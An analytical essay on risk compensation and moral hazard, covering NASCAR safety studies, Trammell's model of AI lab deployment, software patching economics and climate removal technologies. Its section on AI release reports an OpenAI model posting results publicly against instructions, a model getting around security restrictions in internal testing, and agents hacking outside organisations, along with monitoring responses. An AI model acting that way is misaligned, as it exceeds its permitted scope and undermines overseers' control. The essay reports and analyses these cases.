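Accidents on public roads depend on weather, traffic and many other things that researchers struggle to measure. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, instead studied NASCAR, the American stock car racing organisation. Its drivers race similar cars on the same tracks and must use their safety equipment. The study used 21 years of accident reports, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

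*NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) recounts Sobel and Nesbit's finding that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. If this means that each crash is 10 percent less likely to cause injury and that there are 2 percent more crashes, injuries fall by about 8 percent (0.90 × 1.02 ≈ 0.92). Sobel and Nesbit likewise concluded that accidents increase but total injuries fall. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars became safer, so a change in who was racing cannot easily explain the pattern.

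Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied one large safety improvement, a head and neck restraint that NASCAR made compulsory in October 2001. The restraint keeps the driver's head moving with the body in a crash, which prevents a type of skull fracture. They found that the rule led to more accidents and greater risk for spectators and pit crews. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to a passage that the Fraser Institute quotes. Drivers therefore kept most of the benefit, while spectators and pit crews bore some of the additional risk.

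The timing makes it less certain that the rule was responsible. The Washington Times (2001) reported that most drivers were already using the restraint when NASCAR made it compulsory. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* notes that tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002. Drivers may have been responding partly to the walls. That would still be risk compensation, but the restraint's effect would look larger than it was.

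In Formula One, riskier driving may have completely offset the benefits of safety changes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) finds that the changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Racing drivers have more to gain from risk than ordinary drivers. Squeezing through a smaller gap can win a race, but it only gets a commuter home a minute earlier. Higher stakes seem to encourage risk-taking even when the cars stay the same. Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, found more accidents in NASCAR's playoff races.

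Racing drivers also know what protection they have. Ordinary drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer, so a study covering a short period could miss part of the change in how they drive. But even a commuter who knew that crashes were harmless might not drive very differently, because of traffic and speed limits. Fear of injury restrains racing drivers much more, so their driving can change more when that fear lessens.

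### Trammell's model of an AI lab

In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell applied this reasoning to a lab deciding how capable an AI system to deploy. People outside the lab first do an amount of safety work S. The lab then chooses C, which combines how capable its system is with how widely it deploys the system. Humanity survives with probability

exp(−C/S)

This equals 1 when C is zero and falls towards zero as C grows. More safety work slows the fall, so a lab that has done twice as much safety work can deploy twice as much capability at the same risk.

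The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without the system than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

exp(−C/S)(C + k)

Raising C slightly increases the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The lab does best where the two are equal, which gives

C = S − k

If S is less than k, the lab deploys nothing.

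When k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. Doubling the safety work to S = 4 would raise that to about 0.78 if the lab kept C at 1. But the lab responds by choosing C = 3, so the additional safety work lowers the chance of survival to exp(−3/4), or about 0.47.

This can happen because people don't use a technology that is too dangerous. Trammell's example is aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Early safety improvements made flying attractive enough for people to risk it. In the model, the lab deploys nothing at S = 1 and everybody survives.

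The result depends on k. If the lab considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, then k = 0 and the chance of survival is about 0.37 for any amount of safety work, so the offset is complete, as in the LibreTexts example. If k is negative, safety work makes survival more likely. Trammell considers a positive k more typical.

The lab's choice is reasonable by its own standards. When S rises from 2 to 4, its expected value rises from 0.61 × 2, or about 1.2, to 0.47 × 4, or about 1.9. But for someone outside the lab who would benefit just as much from the system and values life without it at 10, expected value falls from about 6.7 to 6.1. People can therefore disagree about whether the extra safety work helped even if they agree on all the probabilities.

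Trammell deliberately leaves the lab's own safety work out of the model, so outside safety work cannot crowd it out. This isolates risk compensation, which in the model can outweigh the benefit of safety work even if safety effort does not fall. The model has only one lab, although Trammell notes that compensation seems to be a greater worry in models with several competing developers.

### When the lab reaches a limit

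So far, we have assumed that the lab can always gain more by deploying more capability. Trammell considers this unrealistic, because at any given time there is a point beyond which more capability would leave the lab worse off. Suppose that this point is C = 3. The lab then follows the same rule until C reaches 3 and stops there.

| Safety work S | Capability C, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability C, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
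|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.78 |

With the limit, safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. At S = 12, the lab would deploy more if it gained anything by doing so, but it doesn't, and survival rises to 0.78. Aviation seems to have followed a similar path, since further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight once flying was common. Flying more recklessly would give passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few saved minutes.

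Trammell recommends safety work that makes a moderately capable system safer but helps less with the highly capable one that the lab is afraid to deploy. Such work gives the lab less reason to move to the more dangerous system.

Trammell also considers a lab that misjudges its safety. Suppose S is 2 but the lab behaves as if it were 4. The lab chooses C = 3, and the true chance of survival is exp(−3/2), or about 0.22, instead of 0.61 with accurate beliefs.

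An expected rescue could have the same effect. A lab might deploy C = 3 today because it expects later research to double the value of existing safety work. If that research never arrives, the chance of survival is 0.22. Even if it arrives in time and works as expected, the chance is 0.47, below the 0.61 the lab would have accepted if it had expected no rescue. In the first section's model, a rescue that arrived as often as expected could leave people safer despite lower effort, but here it leaves them less safe because the lab uses the additional protection to deploy more capable AI.

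### How much safety fears hold developers back

Risk compensation can be large only if the lab would deploy much more capability without safety concerns. Trammell suggests that this is why risk compensation seems stronger in NASCAR than on ordinary roads, and stronger on roads than in aviation. The equivalent question for AI is how much capability developers are holding back because they fear an accident.

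In the comments on Trammell's post, one reader objected that AI developers were holding back very little. If developers always deploy as much as they can, they have no restraint for safety work to relax, so the work is simply good. The reader thought it plausible that this would never change. Safety work could still backfire if developers did start holding back, but the reader expected much of today's technical work to help then too, by giving people a shared understanding of the danger. One unusually optimistic developer would then be less likely to press ahead while the others waited.

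Trammell largely accepted the point about the present and did not claim to know how strong the effect was in AI. But he also argued that developers could become more restrained if they become able to build systems with enormous benefits and large risks. A developer might then stay far below the capability it would choose if safety were no concern, and better safety work could lead it to deploy much more. Trammell gave training on human feedback as a possible early example, since it made models more reliable and may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

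Some of the slowdowns of 2026 suggest that this condition is becoming more realistic, depending on why a developer slowed down. If a model fails the alignment test that Lehane described and OpenAI holds it back, safety concerns are limiting what OpenAI deploys. A new alignment method that let the model pass would make it safer and bring it into use sooner. But a developer that delays a model because it lacks computing power is not showing the restraint that Trammell's argument requires. Nor is an executive who asks governments to slow everyone down while the company keeps deploying all it can.

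The length of a delay matters too. A developer that postpones a release by a few weeks is still close to its limit, like the commuter. One that keeps its strongest system out of use indefinitely is more like the racing driver, because it has a lot to gain once the danger recedes. If a law caps capability outright, better safety work cannot lead the developer past the cap, but it can still lead to more capable systems if the law lets the developer deploy whatever passes a safety test.

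A slowdown shows only that a developer has room to compensate. To measure compensation, a researcher would have to find out whether a safety advance led the developer to deploy a more capable system than it otherwise would have. The developer could take months to respond, and the advance would make people safer until it did. A study that ended too early would record this benefit but miss the response.

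## Software sold first and patched later

Software companies often release programs with faults and send out repairs, called patches, once people are using the software. A company that cuts testing short usually expects to rescue itself by making the repairs later, whereas a bank that expects a bailout is counting on other people's money. The software company may only be postponing work until after the release. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether it makes the repairs and how much harm the faults do in the meantime.

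### How long to test

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in patching it afterwards. A later release gives the firm more time to remove faults but makes customers wait. The two choices depend on each other, because a firm that can patch more faults after release has less reason to delay it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose each week of use is worth $1 to a customer, and each fault that is never fixed costs them 10 cents. Testing removes a tenth of the remaining faults each week. With 200 faults left, another week of testing removes about 20 and saves each customer $2, more than the $1 they lose by waiting. With 100 left, another week saves only $1, so the firm has no reason to keep testing.

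Now let the firm hire a patching team that will fix half of the remaining faults after release. Half of the faults that testers find would then have disappeared anyway, so another week of testing at 200 faults saves each customer only $1. The firm stops there and releases about seven weeks sooner. In general, the number of faults at release is

v/(ahq)

where v is the value of a week's use, a is the share of remaining faults that a week of testing removes, h is the harm that one unfixed fault does to one customer, and q is the share of faults that the firm will leave unpatched.

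The firm makes less effort before release, and its program is worse at first. But the patching team then cuts the 200 faults to 100, the same number the program would have had if the firm couldn't patch it, and customers have had seven more weeks of use. A buggy release is therefore weak evidence that a firm has been careless.

### Why a larger market gets a buggier release

A patch costs about as much to provide to a thousand users as to a million, because copying it costs almost nothing. In the example, an earlier release is worth about $7 to each customer. A patching team that costs $1 million is therefore worth hiring for a million customers, who would gain about $7 million, but not for 100,000, who would gain about $700,000. If the firm can charge for that benefit, it will release the software sooner and with more faults in the larger market, and patch more of them.

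A carmaker that had to spend $10 repairing each car, by contrast, would be worse off under the same plan whether it had sold a thousand cars or a million. So in *Sell First, Fix Later*, market size doesn't affect the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases its product with more faults than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in repairs after release.

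The software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. Market size also helps explain this. Suppose 200,000 people would each gain $7 from an earlier release, but half of them cannot afford the monopolist's price. Society would gain $1.4 million from a patching team that costs $1 million, but the monopolist counts only the $700,000 its customers gain. It therefore hires no team and tests for another seven weeks.

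An earlier version of the model, in Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), included a competitor. In that version, the firm whose product customers value more releases its software earlier and with more faults than a monopolist would, and again invests more in patching.

### Whether the patches arrive

Like a government that promises not to rescue anyone, a firm that promises to patch its software can later gain by breaking its promise. Customers pay more for a program that they expect the firm to repair, but once they have paid, the firm could save $1 million by leaving the faults alone. Concern for its reputation may be enough to make it fix them. Someone who discovers a security flaw may also get the firm to hurry by publishing the flaw instead of reporting it privately, though this alerts attackers as well as customers.

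Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found that publicly disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalysed data that the original researchers had shared, covering 2001 to 2003. In a simple comparison, published flaws went unpatched for longer. The post suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took about 35 percent longer when a flaw stayed private, or 63 percent longer in a revised version. But this interpretation seems backwards. The statistical model estimates how readily patches appear, so its positive average effect for private disclosure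 would normally mean faster patches. The reanalysis is therefore poor support for the original finding.

In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several vendors had in common. They found evidence that the time a vendor took to patch depended on its direct rivals and on vendors in other markets that shared the flaw. Vendors are thus more reliable at fixing their software later when outsiders can see whether they have done it.

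### When fixing things later is sound

Releasing early makes sense if people find the faults by using the product, the faults do little harm before the repair, the repair reaches everyone, and the vendor pays.

Ordinary use reveals many faults that testers miss. August and Niculescu (2013) explain in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* that testers often cannot reproduce a customer's error because it depends on the other software on that customer's computer. Many programs therefore send the vendor a report when they crash. Mozilla, the browser maker, received 2.5 million such reports a day in 2010. Microsoft said error reports helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP through the program's second large update.

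However, August and Niculescu found that better reporting can be a reason to delay release, for example when a firm's code has many faults and each report is expensive to process. Such a firm may do better to remove more faults itself before customers start sending reports.

The harm that faults do before they are repaired also has to be small compared with the benefit of early release. With a million customers, the patching team in the example costs $1 per customer and early release is worth $7, so the plan is worthwhile only if the faults cost each customer less than $6 before the team fixes them. August and Niculescu assume that damage grows with both the number of faults and the number of users, so a fault does less damage if the vendor catches it while few people have the program.

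A patch protects only people who install it. Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack, which locked people's files for ransom, hit more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries.

If the vendor does not pay for the harm, it will stop testing too soon. Suppose half of the 10 cents of harm from each fault falls on outsiders. A firm that ignores their losses and has no patching team will stop testing at 200 faults instead of 100, and nobody will fix the extra 100 later. This is moral hazard, whereas the earlier release at 200 faults was not.

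Making vendors liable for every loss has a drawback, though. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* finds that a vendor facing such liability tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the product. It favours security standards where attackers rarely strike before a patch exists, because vendors in that situation have too little incentive to make their software secure. Where such attacks are more likely, it favours making vendors share the cost of patching.

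### Bad answers, published weights and irreversible actions

A chatbot's bad answers come closest to meeting these conditions. The developer usually runs the chatbot on its own computers, so it can replace a faulty model for every user at once. Most wrong answers do little damage, and users report many of them. But a program can report its own crash, whereas someone who believes a false answer about a medicine has no reason to report it. That person also bears the harm, unless a court makes the developer pay.

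Running the product itself does shift some other costs to the vendor, but bearing more of the cost of defects does not necessarily make a vendor more cautious. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) models vendors that host their own software and finds that they release it earlier and with more defects than vendors whose customers run it, and patch a smaller share of those defects. The number left after patching may still be lower than is socially efficient. These findings concern ordinary software costs, not medical harm.

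Repairing a model later works much less well once its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and change it. Outsiders may find faults quickly, and the developer can publish a corrected version, but this doesn't replace the copies people already have. WannaCry's victims had failed to install a patch that would have protected them, whereas someone who wants to misuse an AI model has a reason to keep the faulty version.

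How much this matters depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a developer discovered that such a model's safeguards were easy to remove only after publishing its weights, it would be too late to help. OpenAI's statement of its safety principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, says that a developer sharing weights should consider how a malicious party could modify the model.

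An AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, can also do harm that no patch will undo. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that agents from OpenAI and several other firms had hacked outside organisations. A developer can correct an agent after such an incident, but that does not make stolen data secret again. People may discover the fault through use, but by then it has already caused the harm they wanted to avoid. Compensation cannot make up for a death, though it can cover a financial loss.

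A milder case at OpenAI shows how quickly an action can become irreversible. During an internal test, a model posted a research result to a public website, despite instructions to share results only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Although this result was harmless, the company would have had just as little chance of recalling a dangerous one.

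### The argument for gradual release

Developers argue that they need to observe the current system in use to learn how to make the next one safe, which is a better argument for early release than that they can always fix things later. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to AI that could transform the world. Developers could have done little to prepare for that except practise and treat weak systems with unusual caution. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and favours what it calls iterative deployment, in which each release provides evidence about misuse and failures and gives society time to adapt.

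The strongest recent case for fixing problems after deployment comes from OpenAI's account of a model built to work alone for long periods. The company first gave the model to a limited number of staff and monitored its actions. The model sometimes got around security restrictions, a behavior that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access only after this check.

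Limited release helps meet the conditions for later repair. With few users, a fault does less harm before somebody notices it, and the developer can withdraw the model from all of them. Lessons from the release also make future safety work easier, so deferring that work until they are available can be justified. But replaying known failures is a weak test of whether the safeguards will catch new kinds. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Limiting access to a hundred people also does not help much if a single agent can do irreversible damage.

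Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's statement of its principles subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The disagreement is partly about who should have to prove what. A developer can reasonably release a chatbot without proving that every answer will be right, because it can easily correct most mistakes. The same standard would be reckless for published weights or a powerful agent, since the proof of danger might itself be a disaster.

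Gradual release also cannot prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that training and internal testing become riskier as models become more capable. After an incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

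OpenAI had previously focused this monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It may have misjudged the danger of the other runs, or it may have put off monitoring them because it expected to be able to do so later.

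## Climate policy and the promise of a future technology

A government that delays cutting emissions may be hoping that a later technology will undo the damage, much as a software company plans to fix its program after release. The company already knows how to write patches, but nobody has yet deliberately cooled the planet, or removed carbon dioxide from the air at anywhere near the scale that many climate plans assume.

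Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. The cooling would last only as long as the spraying, and carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans. Carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air, using methods such as planting forests, burning plants for energy and burying the resulting carbon, and chemical filtering, known as direct air capture. Critics worry that the promise of either technology weakens efforts to cut emissions. Researchers have mostly tested this on members of the public and found little effect, but the plans that governments rely on give stronger grounds for worry.

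### What people do after reading about a remedy

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave people in Germany €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Among the 658 people in the final sample, those who had read only about climate change bought 4.00 offsets on average, while those who had also read about spraying particles, including its risks and benefits, bought 4.59. The difference was not statistically significant at first, but it rose to 0.77 and became significant after the researchers adjusted for education, attitudes and other factors.

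That adjustment is open to question. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, point out that some of these factors came from questions people answered after reading the text, and the text may have changed their answers. Merk and colleagues also dropped almost half of the people who finished the experiment, mostly for answering too quickly. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large fall in effort than for an increase.

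Later studies with larger samples have mostly found no effect. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) mixed texts on climate change with texts on abortion and gene editing to hide their interest in climate. Their 2,284 American participants could give up to 30 pence of their earnings to charity. Of those who had read about solar geoengineering, 15.4 percent gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3 percent of those who had read about ordinary ways to cut emissions and 14.8 percent of those who had read about neither. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect on the chance of giving was smaller than 5 percentage points. A modest effect is still possible, and a fall of 4 points from about 15 percent would mean losing more than a quarter of the donors.

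Merk and Wagner (2023) ran an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people and found that mentioning either technology made little or no difference to support for an environmental organisation, except when the message or the messenger was extreme. Antoan and colleagues asked 2,509 Americans about eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. Balanced information about solar geoengineering did not significantly change average support for these policies.

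Some studies have found that the prospect of a remedy weakens support for emission cuts. Campbell-Arvai, Hart, Raimi and Wolske (2017) surveyed 984 American adults and found that reading about carbon removal in general, or about direct air capture, made climate change seem less threatening, and that people who felt less threatened supported emission cuts less. This indirect effect was stronger among conservatives. In some cases, reading about removal also directly increased support, which partly offset the indirect effect. Reading about reforestation did not reduce the sense of threat. Wolske suggested to the University of Chicago that this might be because people expect forests to remove little carbon, or because planting trees seems more natural.

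The indirect effect is weaker evidence than a fall in overall support would be. The researchers could randomly assign what people read but not how threatened they felt, so something else may explain why less worried people support fewer climate policies. The same four researchers later ran two more experiments on carbon removal, which found very small effects or none, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022).

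How a text describes the remedy seems to matter more than whether people hear of it. Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that Americans became less supportive of emission cuts after reading that solar geoengineering was a major solution and that little else would be necessary. Describing it as a partial solution was less likely to reduce support. Most of the other experiments used balanced texts that resemble this milder description, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a confident promise.

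### Why a drastic remedy can raise concern

News of a drastic remedy can also make the problem seem more serious. If scientists are seriously considering spraying sulphur compounds into the sky, people may infer that climate change is worse than they thought. In the first section's model, a developer's effort was (1 − r)L/k, where r is the chance of rescue and L is the loss from failure. Suppose someone with L = 40 and k = 100 hears of a remedy and comes to expect rescue with probability 0.2. Their effort would fall from 0.40 to 0.32. But if the news also raises their estimate of the loss to 60, their effort rises to 0.48.

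People may also fear the remedy itself. Let c be the harm it does when somebody uses it. The best effort is then

e = [(1 − r)L + rc]/k

With L = 40 and r = 0.5, a harmless remedy lowers effort to 0.20, and a remedy that does harm worth 20 lowers it to 0.30. If the remedy does harm worth 60, effort rises to 0.50, because preventing the problem also avoids the harm from the remedy. In general, a remedy raises effort only when people consider it worse than the problem but think somebody may use it anyway.

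Merk and colleagues found some support for both explanations. Of the people who read about spraying particles, 42 percent said it made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3 percent said it made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so greater alarm cannot be the whole explanation. Merk and colleagues think many people were trying to prevent a future in which governments would resort to spraying. However, people who did not object to laboratory research on spraying also bought more offsets, which fits this explanation less well.

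The study by Antoan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Reading their text on solar geoengineering strengthened participants' belief that, without emission cuts now, the world might have to use unproven and harmful technologies later. It also reduced their confidence that technology could solve climate change without large cuts. Both effects were modest (about 0.20 and 0.14 standard deviations), and support for climate policies did not clearly increase. Fear of geoengineering also does not always motivate support for emission cuts. Raimi and colleagues found that describing geoengineering as disastrous lowered that support.

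### A game with citizens and a policymaker

Survey respondents give up very little when they support a policy. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes an experiment, first published in 2022, in which relying on a rescue could cost people money. The researchers recruited people online and put them in groups of five. Four people in each group played citizens, who had 100 tokens each, worth one cent apiece. A simulated disaster would wipe out everybody's tokens unless the citizens together paid 160 tokens to prevent it.

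The fifth player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering at no cost. Geoengineering would either prevent the disaster completely or have no effect. The policymaker knew its chance of success, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, but the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used it.

Citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. Andrews and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which half of the citizens did not know the possible chances of success, so they could imagine a near-certain rescue. Citizens still contributed about 50 tokens each in every version, though very slightly less when the instructions mentioned geoengineering.

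However, the rules made contributing the sensible choice. If geoengineering works half the time, citizens who all pay nothing can expect to keep 50 tokens each, while citizens who all pay 40 keep 60. The game tested whether people trust an unreliable rescue too much, and they did not. It cannot show that people would keep paying for protection when a rescue is likely to work. If citizens knew that the chance was 90 percent, they could expect to keep 90 tokens by paying nothing, so it would be reasonable for them to contribute less.

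When geoengineering had a 90 percent chance of success, 99 percent of the policymakers used it, but at 10 percent only 39 percent did. Using it was free and could not make matters worse, so withholding it only gave up a chance of preventing the disaster. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the policymakers thought citizens would contribute less if they expected a rescue. The citizens showed no such moral hazard, but the policymakers' fear of it still did harm in this game. Real geoengineering could itself cause damage, which would give real policymakers a better reason to withhold it.

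None of these experiments observed a government or a company deciding how much to cut its own emissions. Merk and colleagues say that their results do not show how policymakers and interest groups would respond. Wagner goes further in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), arguing that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want.

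### How climate pathways came to rely on removal

Governments judge their climate targets partly by modelled pathways, which show how emissions could change over the century while keeping warming below a limit. Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people add to the air, so a temperature limit implies a carbon budget. If the remaining budget were 800 billion tonnes and the world emitted 40 billion a year, the budget would run out in 20 years. If a modeller assumed that later generations would remove 600 billion tonnes, the world could emit 1,400 billion, which would take 35 years at the same rate. Temperatures may exceed the limit in the meantime and fall later, which climate researchers call overshoot.

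An assumption on this scale is not unusual. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, projects a need to remove 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes this century. They also cite estimates that direct air capture could remove up to 5 billion tonnes a year, and that burning plants and burying the carbon could remove up to another 5 billion. Even if both reached their maximum, removing 600 billion tonnes would take 60 years.

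Modellers usually look for the cheapest pathway, and they count future costs at less than present ones. If cutting a tonne today costs $100 and removing it in 45 years will cost $300, then at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the later removal is equivalent to spending about $33 today. The cheapest pathway will therefore postpone much of the work if the modeller assumes the future technology will be available.

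The answer can change if the technology might fail. Suppose removal has a 50 percent chance of working, and a tonne left in the air does damage worth $200 today. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.5 × $33 + 0.5 × $200, or about $117, which is more than the $100 it costs to cut the tonne now. With these figures, waiting is cheaper only if removal has more than about a 60 percent chance of working. Counting the damage the tonne does before its removal would raise that threshold.

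In 2015, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C. Carbon dioxide removal then became harder to leave out of climate scenarios. According to *Ethics of negative emissions*, about 87 percent of the IPCC's scenarios for 2°C and all of those for 1.5°C include removal technologies.

### A gamble or a life preserver

In *The trouble with negative emissions*, the climate scientists Anderson and Peters (2016) called this reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They objected to planning on removal, but not to researching it or even using it. They wanted governments to cut emissions on the assumption that removal would not work at scale, so that any success would be a bonus.

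Anderson and Peters also criticised modellers for generally reporting net emissions, meaning emissions minus removals. A pathway with 15 billion tonnes of emissions and 10 billion tonnes of removals has the same net figure as one with 5 billion tonnes of emissions and no removals, but only the first fails if the removal technology doesn't work. In the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, Anderson said that many decision makers and even climate academics did not understand how far the models depended on unproven technology. If he was right, some governments were relying on future carbon removal without knowing it.

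Anderson considers the gamble unjust because, if it fails, the harm would fall on later generations, especially in poor and vulnerable places, rather than on those who took it. A government that delays may therefore be acting in its own interest even when its plan is bad for everybody affected.

Defenders of removal replied that calling it a gamble would sideline options the world may need. They compared removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if the rescue might fail. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to the trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent because a technology that nobody has developed yet might save them.

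Each comparison suits a different decision. Carbon dioxide already in the air is like the person in the water, and developing a way to remove it can hardly be a mistake if the cost is reasonable. When a government is deciding whether to emit another tonne, the person is still on the bank. Neither comparison captures the modellers' defence, which is that a pathway shows what would meet a target under stated assumptions, and when cuts come too late, the calculation may have no solution without removal. Anderson himself said that meeting the 1.5°C goal without removal would have required the world economy to stop emitting carbon within a decade.

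Climate policy has since come to rely on removal more openly. Schumer writes in *What Are Net-Negative Emissions?* (2026) that reaching net zero by mid-century is no longer enough to meet the 1.5°C goal, so the world will have to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits. BusinessGreen's *The Great Carbon Suck* (2026) reports that removal was widely accepted at COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, as part of the response to overshoot. But the industry has not kept pace with the need for removal. It is still small, and its American market is shrinking, according to Schumer's *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* (2026).

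### When promised removal replaces cuts

The history of the pathways does not prove that the promise of removal slowed emission cuts. Cuts are expensive and politically difficult, and governments might have made just as few without that promise. Or they might have given up on the 2°C target instead of cutting faster. Measuring the effect would require knowing what the same governments would have done if modellers had left removal out of the pathways, and no comparison group exists.

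McLaren (2020) tries to estimate how much could be at stake if removal discourages emission cuts, which researchers call mitigation deterrence. The paper considers removals that never arrive, removals that replace cuts instead of adding to them, and extra emissions that the pursuit of removal causes indirectly. For example, suppose a country would have cut 90 million tonnes, but after hearing about removal it plans to cut 60 and remove 40. The new plan looks better by 10 million tonnes. But if only 10 million tonnes of removal arrive, the total is 70, which is less than the 90 it would have cut without the promise. The country needs at least 30 million tonnes of removal to break even, or 35 if building and running the equipment emits another 5 million.

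When a ministry plans how to meet an emissions target, each tonne of carbon it expects to remove in the future allows it to plan one tonne less of cuts, even if nobody has become less worried about the climate. This danger can remain even when surveys find almost no effect on individuals, because a person who reads a paragraph about carbon removal has no emissions budget to adjust.

A promised rescue can also discourage work on other rescues. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models an economy in which solar geoengineering works like a put option, a financial contract that limits its holder's losses. If geoengineering is certain to continue, it suppresses both green energy and research on carbon removal. If it might stop abruptly, removal research recovers disproportionately, because only removal can clear the accumulated carbon whose warming the geoengineering was hiding. Even so, under the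 model's main assumptions, there is less removal research with geoengineering than without it until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today. These results depend on assumptions about the economy, and nobody has observed them in practice.

### The closer comparison for an AI company

An AI company deciding how much safety work to do this year is more like the ministry than the survey respondent. It has a budget, a schedule and often a target for acceptable risk, and it can leave part of the work to a later technology, as some developers' research plans already do. Its safety effort can therefore fall even if its staff feel no safer.

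Fear may have led Merk's participants to buy more offsets, since many of them saw spraying particles into the sky as a threat. That fear is also likely to be weaker inside such a company. The company wants to build more capable AI anyway, so the prospect of using it as a remedy gives the company little reason to work harder on safety now. Employees who consider that remedy more dangerous than the original problem might respond as Merk's participants did, but they may not control the budget.

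The evidence on institutions is weaker because it comes from plans and models rather than randomised comparisons. It does suggest that when a company says it expects its next system to meet a safety target, researchers should check whether the forecast separates the risk the company can reduce with existing methods from the risk it expects future tools to remove. A forecast that combines the two would, like a net emissions figure, look the same whether most of the work was already under way or depended on a technology that did not yet exist.

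## Leaving alignment research to future AI

An AI company can leave part of its safety work to a technology it does not have yet, as governments have done with carbon removal. Such a company is most likely to count on automated alignment research. Early versions already exist, and the companies that hope to rely on the technology are building it themselves.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. The company said openly that it had no solution. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) recounts that the plan was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. People would first solve the smaller problem of building this researcher, which would then help them work out how to control superintelligence.

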